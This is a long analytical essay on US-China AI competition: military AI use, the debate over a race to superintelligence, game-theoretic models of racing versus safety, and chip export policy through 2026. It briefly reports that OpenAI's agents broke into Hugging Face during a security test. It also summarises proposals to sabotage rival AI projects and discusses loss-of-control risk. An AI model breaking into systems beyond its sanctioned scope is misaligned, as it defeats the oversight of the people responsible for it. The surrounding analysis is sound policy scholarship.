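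DeepSeek's models are even easier to get, because the company publishes them for anyone to download. Reuters reported in October 2025 that about a dozen PLA tenders from that year mentioned DeepSeek. The state-owned arms maker Norinco advertised a military vehicle that used a DeepSeek model to drive itself at 50 kilometres an hour. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed that a DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield situations in 48 seconds, work they said would take human planners 48 hours. Norinco's advertising and the researchers' claim are weak evidence of what units in the field can do. In June 2025, a U.S. official told Reuters that DeepSeek was willingly helping China's military and intelligence services, but gave no public proof.

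American forces are further along than China's in using AI. They have worked on Maven, a system that finds possible targets in images and other data, since 2017, and used it to help choose targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024. A CSET study of exercises with Maven found that about 20 soldiers could do targeting work that had occupied some 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. But it delivered only hundreds of the thousands of cheap autonomous drones it had promised by August 2025 under its Replicator programme.

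On this evidence, the United States leads in military AI because it has more experience and access to better models and chips. How much this lead matters near Taiwan is uncertain. The PLA mainly needs to recognise ships, sort radar signals and steer drones. These tasks take little computing power once the model is trained, though very large models might make computing power matter more.

### Power and aims in dispute

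Elbridge Colby, who led the drafting of the 2018 defence strategy and has been the Pentagon's policy chief since 2025, makes the strongest case for alarm. In *The Strategy of Denial* (2021) he argued that China wants to dominate Asia, the world's largest market, and could do it one country at a time. If it took Taiwan while others stood aside, the Philippines or Vietnam would conclude that American protection was worth little and would make terms with Beijing. China could then set the conditions on which Americans trade with half the world. This argument depends on the military balance at each place China might attack, where it can concentrate its forces, so it does not require China to be America's equal worldwide.

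Rush Doshi, who later worked on China policy in Biden's White House, read decades of Communist Party texts for evidence of China's motives. In *The Long Game* (2021), he described a strategy he found in them, which had three phases. After 1989 China quietly tried to blunt American power, after 2008 it began building its own order in Asia, and from about 2017 it expanded its aims to the whole world. In 2025 he and Kurt Campbell, a former deputy secretary of state, argued that Americans also underestimate China's size. China has about twice the manufacturing capacity of the United States, and they thought the United States could match China only together with its allies.

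Michael Beckley of Tufts University objects that size is misleading. A country must feed, police and care for its people before it can use its wealth abroad, and China has 1.4 billion of them. Beckley therefore multiplies a country's economic output by its output per person. In 2024 China's output was about 64 percent of America's, but by this measure its power was only about 10 percent:

(18.7 trillion × 13,300) ÷ (29.2 trillion × 85,800) ≈ 0.10.

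The correction is sensible but much too strong, since by the same formula Switzerland is about three times as powerful as Russia. Doshi and Campbell would reply that poor workers can still build many ships, and Colby would reply that average income matters little in a short war close to China's shore. Beckley also thinks a weaker China could be dangerous. He and Hal Brands argued in 2022 that a power whose rise is ending may attack while it still can.

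Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth of Dartmouth College accept that China is the clear number two but deny that this makes it a peer. In 2023 they argued that the United States still has no equal in its ability to use force around the world, and that a rival would need decades to develop the submarines, satellites and skills to match it. The figures on bases and tankers support their argument. Colby can accept all of this and still want more forces near Taiwan, because his argument is about Asia.

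David Kang, Jackie Wong and Zenobia Chan challenged the claim about motive. In "What Does China Want?" (2025), they used some 12,000 articles and hundreds of Xi's speeches to examine phrases that Americans often quote as signs of ambition, such as "struggle" and "the East is rising and the West is declining". They concluded that China wants to keep its government stable, protect its borders and trade, and hold or recover territories it already regards as its own. They argued that these aims are old and limited, and that a hostile American military posture may create the tension it is supposed to deter.

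They look at every use of a phrase, so they are less likely than Doshi to pick only the alarming ones. The weakness of their method is that governments choose their public words for effect. Doshi gives more weight to texts written for party officials, who need to know what the leadership actually wants. If a state's aims grow with its power, as Mearsheimer argued earlier, a record of modest aims from decades when China was weaker predicts little.

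Taiwan is the hardest case for Kang and his co-authors. They say the region accepts it as Chinese, but many governments merely take note of Beijing's claim, and most people in Taiwan do not want to be ruled by Beijing. An old and limited aim can also still lead to a major war. Some scholars think war is unlikely. An essay in the China Leadership Monitor argues that Beijing regards Taiwan mainly as a political problem and has shown little interest in risking a fight. The Pentagon sees a growing effort to force unification through constant pressure, and cites the repeated absence of the word "peaceful" from major Chinese statements on unification. It also notes that Beijing's Taiwan office still calls peaceful unification its basic policy.

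The evidence for global military ambition is weaker. The Pentagon wrote in its 2025 report that China aims to displace the United States as the world's most powerful nation, but that its military currently focuses on the First Island Chain. The Pentagon called it "logical" that a richer China would build forces able to operate worldwide, and cited Xi's goal of a "world-class" military by 2049. This forecast is based on China's wealth and slogans. It can be checked against later events, because fighting far from home would require many more tankers, supply ships and foreign bases, all of which take years to build and are hard to hide.

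## 2024 to 2026: is there a race to superintelligence?

U.S. officials had talked since 2017 about staying ahead of China, which would need many years to become a global military power. From 2024, some Americans argued that the contest could end much sooner, because the first country to build superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at most mental work) would dominate all the others.

### From an essay to a government plan

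In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that was widely read in Washington. He estimated that the computing power used for developers' best models was growing about threefold each year, and that better methods were roughly tripling what developers got from each unit of it. He thought AGI was plausible by 2027 if both trends held. He argued that many copies of such a system could then do AI research and might fit a decade of progress into a year. Superintelligence would follow and give its owner "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes that line as an explicit statement of what the case for racing assumes.

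That November the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, with long-term government contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The commission made this its leading recommendation but offered very little evidence that China was racing for AGI.

On 20 January 2025, the day of Trump's second inauguration, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a "reasoning" model, which writes out its working before it answers. DeepSeek published its training method, which OpenAI had kept secret for o1, the first well-known reasoning model, launched four months earlier. DeepSeek's engineers gave a model mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check, had it try each problem many times, and adjusted its parameters to favour the attempts that scored above the average for that problem. An early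 version, which saw no worked examples during this stage of training, learned to write longer workings and recheck its steps. On AIME, a difficult American school mathematics contest, R1 scored 79.8 percent and o1 79.2 percent.

The cost surprised people as much as the scores. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of V3, the model underneath R1, took 2.79 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800s, or $5.6 million at $2 an hour. That leaves out salaries, earlier experiments and the price of buying the chips, but the run really was small. V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

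6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

This is less than a tenth of the computation that Meta used for the largest Llama 3.1 model. A week after the release, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day.

People cited R1 as support for policies they already favoured. David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, said it showed that Trump had been right to cancel Biden's executive order on AI safety, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued that it made chip controls more important.

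The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025 as *Winning the Race*, opens by claiming that the country is "in a race to achieve global dominance" and promises to win it as America won the space race (Arbel and Tokson, *The AI Race Isn't Real*, 2026). But the goal had changed. Sacks said that winning meant a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's", and his colleague Sriram Krishnan dismissed talk of imminent AGI as a harmful distraction that events had all but disproved, according to Transformer.

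People use "AI race" to describe two different contests, one economic and one military. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* compares the economic contest to securing oil supplies and the military one to building nuclear weapons. A country can win half the world's customers without being able to disarm an enemy, so evidence that China competes hard for customers does not show that it is trying to build a decisive weapon.

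### What the argument needs

The argument for racing to superintelligence runs as follows:

1. The first country to reach superintelligence will gain lasting dominance.
2. China is trying to reach it and might succeed.
3. The United States must therefore get there first.

The argument has force even for someone who doubts its premises. A government that sees only a one in ten chance that the first premise is true still faces a large danger, and it cannot wait for proof, because proof would come only once China had built a superintelligence. U.S. officials also have reasons to worry that don't depend on superintelligence. In *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, Drexel (2026) thinks they are right to fear for America's military and economic advantage, since AI will change everything from weapons to medicine.

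However, the conclusion does not quite follow. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* separates the claim that an American project looks like a good bet from the claim that it remains one after rivals react. Racing could speed up China's work, provoke an attack or tempt the front-runner to skip safety work. The argument therefore also needs the premise that racing leaves the United States safer despite these risks.

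### Would a lead last?

Arbel and Tokson doubt that there is a race to superintelligence, because knowledge spreads to competitors. Google published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. OpenAI said little about how o1 worked, but its release showed competitors that the approach was worth copying. Spies could help followers catch up even sooner, since the models are stored in the networked data centres of private companies. If this is right, a leader who speeds up also speeds up the follower.

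Arbel and Tokson admit some exceptions. Makers of stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet machines have kept their leads for decades because these products depend on factories and unwritten know-how. But AI also depends on such factories for its chips. Huawei's 2026 output is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, measured in computing power, so if AI systems start doing the research, American companies could run many more of them. This is a good reason to expect an American lead to persist, but it is a manufacturing advantage that the United States has whether or not it races.

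The strongest argument that a lead could become permanent is that AI could speed up AI research. Suppose the United States is six months ahead when its systems begin to do research ten times as fast as people. By the time China reaches the same point, the United States has made what would have been five years of progress at the old speed. China then speeds up too and remains six months behind, but a six-month lead now means having much more powerful technology.

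Arbel and Tokson reply that the lead would endure only if growth were exponential, and that technologies usually show diminishing returns. They expect electricity and industrial capacity to be the eventual limits, and China is strong in both. China added about 430 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, roughly a third of the American total, though they mistakenly write that it added more than the whole American grid has. Even with exponential growth, a lead might not be decisive. If capability doubled every month, a six-month lead would always mean a 64-fold advantage in AI, but no one knows whether that would win a war.

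Katzke and Futerman point out that superintelligence gives decisive military power only if it stops a nuclear state from retaliating, for example by finding all its submarines and mobile launchers. The political scientist James Fearon thinks that countermeasures would defeat such efforts, even by a superintelligence. Even if the leader could prevent retaliation, the rival could resume its own research unless the leader conquered it, destroyed its laboratories or kept threatening it with annihilation. Arbel and Tokson argue that officials who want to "win" in this sense should say so openly. The first premise is therefore a claim about what the winner would be willing to do in the few months or years of its lead.

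### How far behind is China?

Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. It combines many tests into one score and measures how long Chinese models take to match a score that an American model reached first. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that models anyone can download were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Most of the strongest downloadable models are Chinese, so this figure is a rough check on Epoch AI's, although the institute was not comparing countries. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, puts the gap at two to three months. Such public comparisons omit models that companies keep for their own use, and the two institutes' figures predate the models of mid-2026.

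American companies say China stays close partly by copying. In distillation, a developer trains its model on another model's answers, which costs much less than developing the same abilities from scratch. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed only about 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples in a late stage of training its R1 model, so 150,000 well-chosen answers could help noticeably, but nobody could build a leading model from them alone.

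DeepSeek has said that it did not deliberately train R1 on answers from OpenAI's models, though the web pages it collected contained some. Arbel and Tokson mention that V3 repeatedly identifies itself as ChatGPT, which could result from either deliberate training or those web pages. Meta, in turn, reportedly set up teams of engineers to work out DeepSeek's techniques. Critics of the American companies add that they trained their own models on other people's books and websites without asking.

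Distillation can help a company stay close behind its competitors but not overtake them, because the leader has no better model to copy. If Chinese companies rely heavily on distillation, they would be more than seven months behind without it. American companies could then widen their lead by protecting their models better, even if they did not develop new ones any faster.

### Is Beijing trying?

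The main case against the second premise is *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University, one of the scholars who warned about race talk in 2018. He wrote that the story of a China bent on superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote this conclusion and largely agree. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage with the same message, that the existing race to AGI is mainly among American companies.

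Beijing's stated policies are the best evidence for this view. In August 2025 the State Council issued its "AI Plus" policy, which aims to spread AI through factories, hospitals, farms and government offices. It set targets of more than 70 percent penetration for AI devices and software agents by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. Transformer found no mention of AGI or superintelligence in the policy. The five-year plan of March 2026 mentions AGI, but only in a commitment to explore its "development paths". Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, wrote in The Wire China that most influential policy advisers in China do not expect AGI soon and that there was no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. Any serious state project would also require pooling the country's scarce computing power, and the government has not done so.

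Chinese leaders also encourage companies to give their models away. Xi called for open-source development at the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026). A government that saw its best models as the basis for a decisive weapon would be unlikely to want foreigners to download them. However, the policy could change, and it suits a country that is behind, because free models attract users and outside help.

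The evidence on the other side comes mostly from companies. DeepSeek's founder has named AGI as the company's goal. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said at a company conference in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and that the ultimate aim was superintelligence. Transformer counters that Chinese companies invest only a fraction of what American ones do, and compares the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu AI has raised with Microsoft's $13 billion investment in OpenAI. But Zhipu is a small company. Alibaba is backing its ambition with a planned 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, for AI and cloud computing over three years, though American technology companies spend several times that in one year.

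*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Xi's October 2018 order to officials to occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies". The quoted words are about leadership in AI and don't mention superintelligence. A working paper from the Hoover Institution (2026) describes two "barely controlled" races, one among a handful of companies and the other between the two superpowers.

Congress has not created an AGI Manhattan Project, several officials reject the idea that AGI is imminent, and Trump has loosened limits on chip sales, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that the United States has not consistently raced toward superintelligence either. In both countries, some companies are trying to build superintelligence, while the government mostly wants economic and military benefits sooner. The public evidence that China's leaders are racing to superintelligence is therefore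 weak.

Supporters of the argument can rest it on Chinese companies alone, because if one of them succeeded, Beijing could take control of its system, whatever the government had planned in 2025. Aschenbrenner expected the Communist Party to take AGI seriously eventually. His prediction is hard to refute, but it concerns future policy, and American behaviour may affect whether it comes true.

### Would racing make the United States safer?

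Katzke and Futerman accept the first premise for the sake of argument and try to show that it undermines the conclusion. If superintelligence gives decisive military power, China has a strong reason to stop an American project before it succeeds, by cyberattack or even by bombing data centres. The United States could escape this danger in only three cases. China might not understand what was coming, but then it is not racing. The project might stay secret, but that is unlikely when it needs enormous buildings and power supplies. Or China might think it could win, but then the race is so close that nobody can pause for safety.

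The danger of losing control also grows under their assumption. Rivals could match gradual progress, so only a very rapid jump in ability would give the leader a decisive advantage, and a jump that fast would leave engineers the least time to develop ways to control the system. Success would also create a danger at home, because the few people who controlled the system could use it against their own government. Katzke and Futerman do not estimate how likely any of this is, but they argue that anyone who believes a decisive advantage is possible must take these risks equally seriously.

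Rendall and colleagues think preventive war is less likely, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and few would attack a nuclear power over what looks like ordinary computing. But they think an obvious "intelligence explosion" might lead leaders to take risks like those Washington took when it risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They also expect a race to make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous.

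In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed using the threat of attack to prevent a race. Schmidt had led the National Security Commission on AI, and Wang was running Scale AI, a Pentagon contractor, at the time. They opposed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence and instead described "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each side would be deterred from seeking dominance because it expected its rivals to sabotage the attempt. The rivals could spy on the project, then corrupt its training, then damage its power supply or cooling, and as a last resort strike its data centres.

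The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but nuclear deterrence is simpler in some ways. A missile attack is obvious, and the victim can retaliate afterwards. A state relying on sabotage must notice a dangerous project in time, among thousands of ordinary ones, and do enough damage to stop it. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough. The threat of sabotage could also make war more likely if one side mistook a commercial training run for a bid for dominance.

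Katzke and Futerman prefer an agreement, and they use game theory to argue that both countries could keep to one. They think superintelligence is more like a "trust dilemma", in which each side wants to hold back as long as the other does, than like the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which cheating is always the better choice. The table shows what one country gets in each case.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
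|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

If p is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Restraint is better when p is above 1/9, or about 11 percent, so even poor inspections would be enough to make it the better choice. These payoffs follow the paper's text. Its printed table, read by the usual convention, swaps the 2 and the 0, which would make restraint best in every case.

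That result depends heavily on the value of zero given to being left behind. Katzke and Futerman treat this outcome as only slightly worse than an all-out race, even though they assume the loser would be at the winner's mercy. If being left behind is worth −50 instead, restraint makes sense only when p is above 86 percent. If an all-out race is nearly as bad, at −40, the threshold falls to 56 percent. Officials who want to race and scholars who want a treaty can therefore agree on every fact and still disagree about how much worse it is to be left behind than to race.

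An agreement of this kind would have to be quite reliable, but inspection is difficult. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence project would need the largest data centres, which are visible by satellite. Commercial companies also build data centres of that size, though, and the two look the same in satellite images. Katzke and Futerman concede that inspection would get harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed much less computing power.

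### A model of cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models the temptation to skip safety work. Several teams are building a powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

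A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. When e is 1, the team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can accept defeat, which is worth s(1 − e) to it. Or it can win by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, and that is worth about s − Δ. The follower accepts defeat only if

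s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, or s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader can therefore choose a safety level of up to Δ/e, or full safety if its lead is at least e. If it is any more careful, the follower will overtake it with a less safe system.

To apply this to the two countries, suppose full safety would take 12 months of extra work. Nobody knows the real figure. The table gives the chance of a safe outcome.

| American lead | China sees American victory as no better than disaster (e = 1) | China sees it as half as bad (e = 0.5) |
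|---|---|---|
| 2.5 months, within Graylin's range | 21% | 42% |
| 7 months, Epoch AI's average | 58% | 100% |

A longer lead makes the outcome safer, which supports Aschenbrenner's argument that a "healthy lead" would let the United States use some of it to work on safety. It also supports chip controls, if they lengthen the lead. But lower enmity also makes the outcome safer, and in this calculation only the follower's enmity matters. Proposals to use AI to gain overwhelming military superiority, such as Amodei's in 2024, give China more reason to fear an American victory and so to take risks to prevent one.

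The most surprising finding is that information about capabilities can reduce safety. Suppose each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and e is 1. Two teams that know nothing about anyone's capability choose a safety level of 1/2. If they can see each other's positions, the average level is only 1/3, because both teams cut safety when the race is close. With five teams the figures fall to 1/5 and 1/6, which is a reason to worry about a crowded field of American companies even without competition from China.

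The model leaves out treaties, sabotage and any benefit from finishing second. It also treats safety only as a disadvantage, although customers and armies want reliable systems, so some safety work brings enough benefit to offset the disadvantage. The model is useful mainly for showing that who is ahead is only part of the problem.

### Who promoted the race, and what they gained

In May 2026 Transformer, an online publication about AI, traced how the story of an AI race with China spread in Washington. Much of the article's material comes from *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), a paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Snell and Hashim. Transformer reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used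 as a sales pitch".

Others also gained from the arms-race story. Wang told a House subcommittee that China was outspending the United States on AI, and Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. In January 2025 he bought a newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America "must win the AI war". Aschenbrenner started an investment fund shortly after his essays appeared. It mostly buys shares in energy, chip and data-centre companies, and reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. In its comments on the White House's Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited the rivalry to argue for more data centres and looser copyright rules. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the arms-race story a critical asset for American AI firms because it brings them government patronage.

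The race story could be true even though some of its promoters profit from it. Transformer itself accepts that some promoters are sincere, and those who profit disagree about policy. Anthropic used the race to argue for stricter chip controls, while Nvidia said America would win by selling more chips. The critics have interests too. Transformer discloses that its main funder, Open Philanthropy, also supported some of the research groups that shaped Biden's policy. Beijing would also benefit if Americans stopped seeing it as a rival.

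A claim from someone with a stake in it deserves less trust when nobody else can check it, as with Altman's 2017 claim about a secret Chinese project. Huawei's chip output and the scores of Chinese models don't depend on who cites them. The race argument is therefore stronger on China's technical progress, which outsiders can check, than on Beijing's plans, which require inside knowledge.

### China as an argument against slowing down

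Opponents of AI regulation had cited competition with China for years. In 2024 a campaign funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests, would "let China take the lead on AI". At a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell both spoke of beating China, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Vice President JD Vance said that if America paused for safety, Americans might end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, applied the argument to weapons, saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend.

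In April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on AI's dangers with two Chinese experts. One of them, Xue Lan, a professor who advises China's State Council, called the idea of a race "an inaccurate narrative" and proposed "safe zones" for cooperation. The Bitcoin Policy Institute, an advocacy group, portrayed the event as foreign influence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country other than the United States set the global standard.

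The argument grew more urgent that July, when OpenAI's agents, programs that act with little supervision, broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security test. In an August essay Mark Zuckerberg still stressed "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Altman agreed with the aim. Amodei had long argued for keeping AI chips from China, which made it hard to dismiss him as naive about Beijing. Trump rejected the idea within days, writing "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisting that the United States was leading China and would continue to do so.

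Trump's confidence is in tension with his conclusion, because a country with a lead can give up some of it and stay ahead. If China is seven months behind, American companies could spend a few months on safety and keep their lead, provided that they slowed down together and China did not speed up. During a two-year pause, China would probably catch up unless it paused too or ran short of chips. The race argument is therefore much stronger against a long American slowdown than against a short one.

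Some safety measures would not reduce the U.S. lead. Rendall and colleagues propose that the United States publish what it learns about alignment, since no country gains if a rival loses control of its AI. They cite a Cold War precedent in which the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

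## 2025 to 2026: selling chips, blocking chips and talking

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China. It reversed that decision three months later, and in December it agreed to let Chinese companies buy the H200, which does arithmetic nearly seven times as fast. In November 2026 it restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries. Officials said both the sales and the bans were meant to keep the United States ahead of China.

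### Denial or dependence

People who favour denial want to sell China no advanced chips. They argue that Chinese developers have good engineers but too little computing power, and that Chinese factories will need years to make up the shortage, so every chip sold shrinks the American lead. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) cites Amodei, who took this position in January 2026, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who told senators in June that controls on chipmaking machines were crucial to the American edge. Supporters of denial also expect Beijing to build its own chip industry whatever Washington sells, because it has planned to do so since 2014. They predict that Beijing will use imported chips as a stopgap and reject them when it can.

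Supporters of selling chips to China agree with opponents that China is a rival and that the American lead is worth protecting, but they think sales help protect it. Most AI engineers, in China as elsewhere, write programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software for its own chips. Moving years of work to Huawei's less mature software is slow and expensive. A Chinese company that can keep buying from Nvidia has little reason to switch, so Huawei remains short of demanding customers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology. For this strategy to work, the chips sold would have to be better than Huawei's but old enough to keep Chinese developers behind American ones.

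David Sacks and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, were the best-known advocates of this plan. Huang, who has valued China's AI market at $50 billion, has an obvious financial interest. According to The Korea Times, he told investors that "shielding Chinese chipmakers from U.S. competition only strengthens them abroad".

If he is right, Chinese companies should buy many American chips when they can, and Huawei should suffer. But the plan also needs Beijing's consent, which is its weakest point. In 2020 Xi told officials to find an alternative source for every important product. Dependence also gives Washington power only if Washington might cut off the supply, so the more useful that dependence is to the United States, the more reason Beijing has to prevent it.

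### The H20, banned and released

Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just under the 2023 U.S. export limits. When the government stopped its sale to China, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips it could no longer deliver. Three months later the administration "quietly reversed its policy", Becher writes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China. The payment was hard to reconcile with the concern behind the ban, that the chip could help the PLA, since it did not make the chip any less useful to the PLA.

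On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 had a "backdoor" through which outsiders could track it or switch it off. Nvidia denied that it did, but the suspicion had some basis in American politics, because members of Congress had proposed that exported chips report their location. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

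### The H200, licensed and stranded

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, an H100 with more and faster memory, to approved Chinese customers. The H200 scores about 15,800 on the BIS scale, more than three times the limit that had applied since 2022. Within days Sacks, a leading advocate of selling, said that China was rejecting the chips because it wanted independence in semiconductors. The admission was awkward because the plan depended on Chinese buyers.

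BIS wrote the new policy into its rules in January 2026. It had previously presumed that it would refuse such sales, and it now promised to judge each application on its merits. The policy covers chips with a score below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes a second, so BIS had begun to count memory speed, which it ignored in 2022. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the main conditions:

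- Sales to China must not reduce the supply available to American customers.
- Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the quantity shipped to customers in the United States.
- Chinese buyers must screen their own customers.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips.

The testing condition also helped the government collect revenue. The U.S. Constitution forbids taxes on exports but allows them on imports. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring the chips into the United States for testing, which makes them subject to a 25 percent tariff.

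Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, said that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to Financial Express. A House committee revealed that the administration had approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026). If most of these were H200s, they would have supplied about as much computing power as Epoch AI expects from Huawei's entire output in 2026. The possibility that one set of licences could have doubled the computing power Huawei alone could offer is a strong argument for denial.

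The handling of the licences also drew criticism. Nvidia's top lawyer testified that the company had shown the proposed conditions to Alibaba, ByteDance and possibly other Chinese companies, then explained those companies' suggested edits to American officials. Khaleej Times could not establish whether the Commerce Department adopted any of the edits. The department said agencies have long discussed licence conditions with applicants. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cited three unnamed people who alleged that Kessler had pressed his staff to speed up approvals.

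Very few of the licensed chips reached China at first. In July 2026 Washington was still adding approved buyers, but *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described deliveries as negligible. In August Beijing let ByteDance and Tencent import their first H200s, deciding on each import separately. Each company reportedly had American permission for up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

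Nvidia's sales to China of licensed chips from the H200 family then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October. But on 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said it was no longer shipping them and gave no reason. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* cited a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, while several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each. At $30,000 a chip, 600,000 would be worth $18 billion, so either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of them as sales or the estimate is too high.

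In 2026, the Chinese government was the main barrier to Chinese companies buying the H200. Those who wanted to deny China chips had predicted roughly this, unlike those who wanted to sell them. Treasury Secretary Bessent blamed the "paucity of orders" on China's effort to build its own chips. Huang was probably right that Chinese companies wanted American hardware, since they went to some trouble to get it. He can also argue that Beijing would have been more trusting if Washington had not spent years cutting off Huawei and others. That may be so, but it supports a policy the United States could have followed before 2019 and gives little reason to expect selling to work now.

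The episode is a weaker test of Huang's other prediction, that bans make Chinese chipmakers stronger. Chinese chipmakers were growing before the H200 licences and kept growing afterwards, but Beijing let in too few H200s to show whether cheap, plentiful American chips would have hurt Huawei.

### Renting what China could not buy

Chinese companies could also use American chips without importing them, by renting computing power abroad. A developer in Beijing can upload its data to a data center in Malaysia, train a model on the chips there and download the result. BIS had long advised that selling computing power as a service was not an export, because the supplier ships nothing to the user. In October 2023 it barred companies from sending advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" based in China, but it did not specify whether this covered renting.

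Data centres grew rapidly in the countries around China. In January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of capacity, roughly what Meta had worldwide a year earlier. Some of this was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies. When the Trump administration abandoned Biden's diffusion rule in May 2025, BIS issued only a warning about renting. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, it told suppliers to watch for data centres training models for Chinese companies, because the models might serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

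Chinese companies undermined the American strategies of denying China chips and selling it older ones by renting computing power in data centres abroad. Renting gave Chinese developers the computing power that the controls were supposed to withhold, including access to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which no Chinese company could legally buy. It also left them much less reason to want older chips. By November 2026, data centres abroad supplied about 30 percent of Chinese companies' AI computing power, according to a Hutong Research estimate quoted in The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*.

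Unlike renting, smuggling means illegally shipping the chips into China. A study described in The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* claimed to find numerical traces in published Chinese models that suggested training on Blackwell chips. Even if the claim is right, it would not show where the chips were, so they could have been either smuggled or rented.

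### The rule of 16 November 2026

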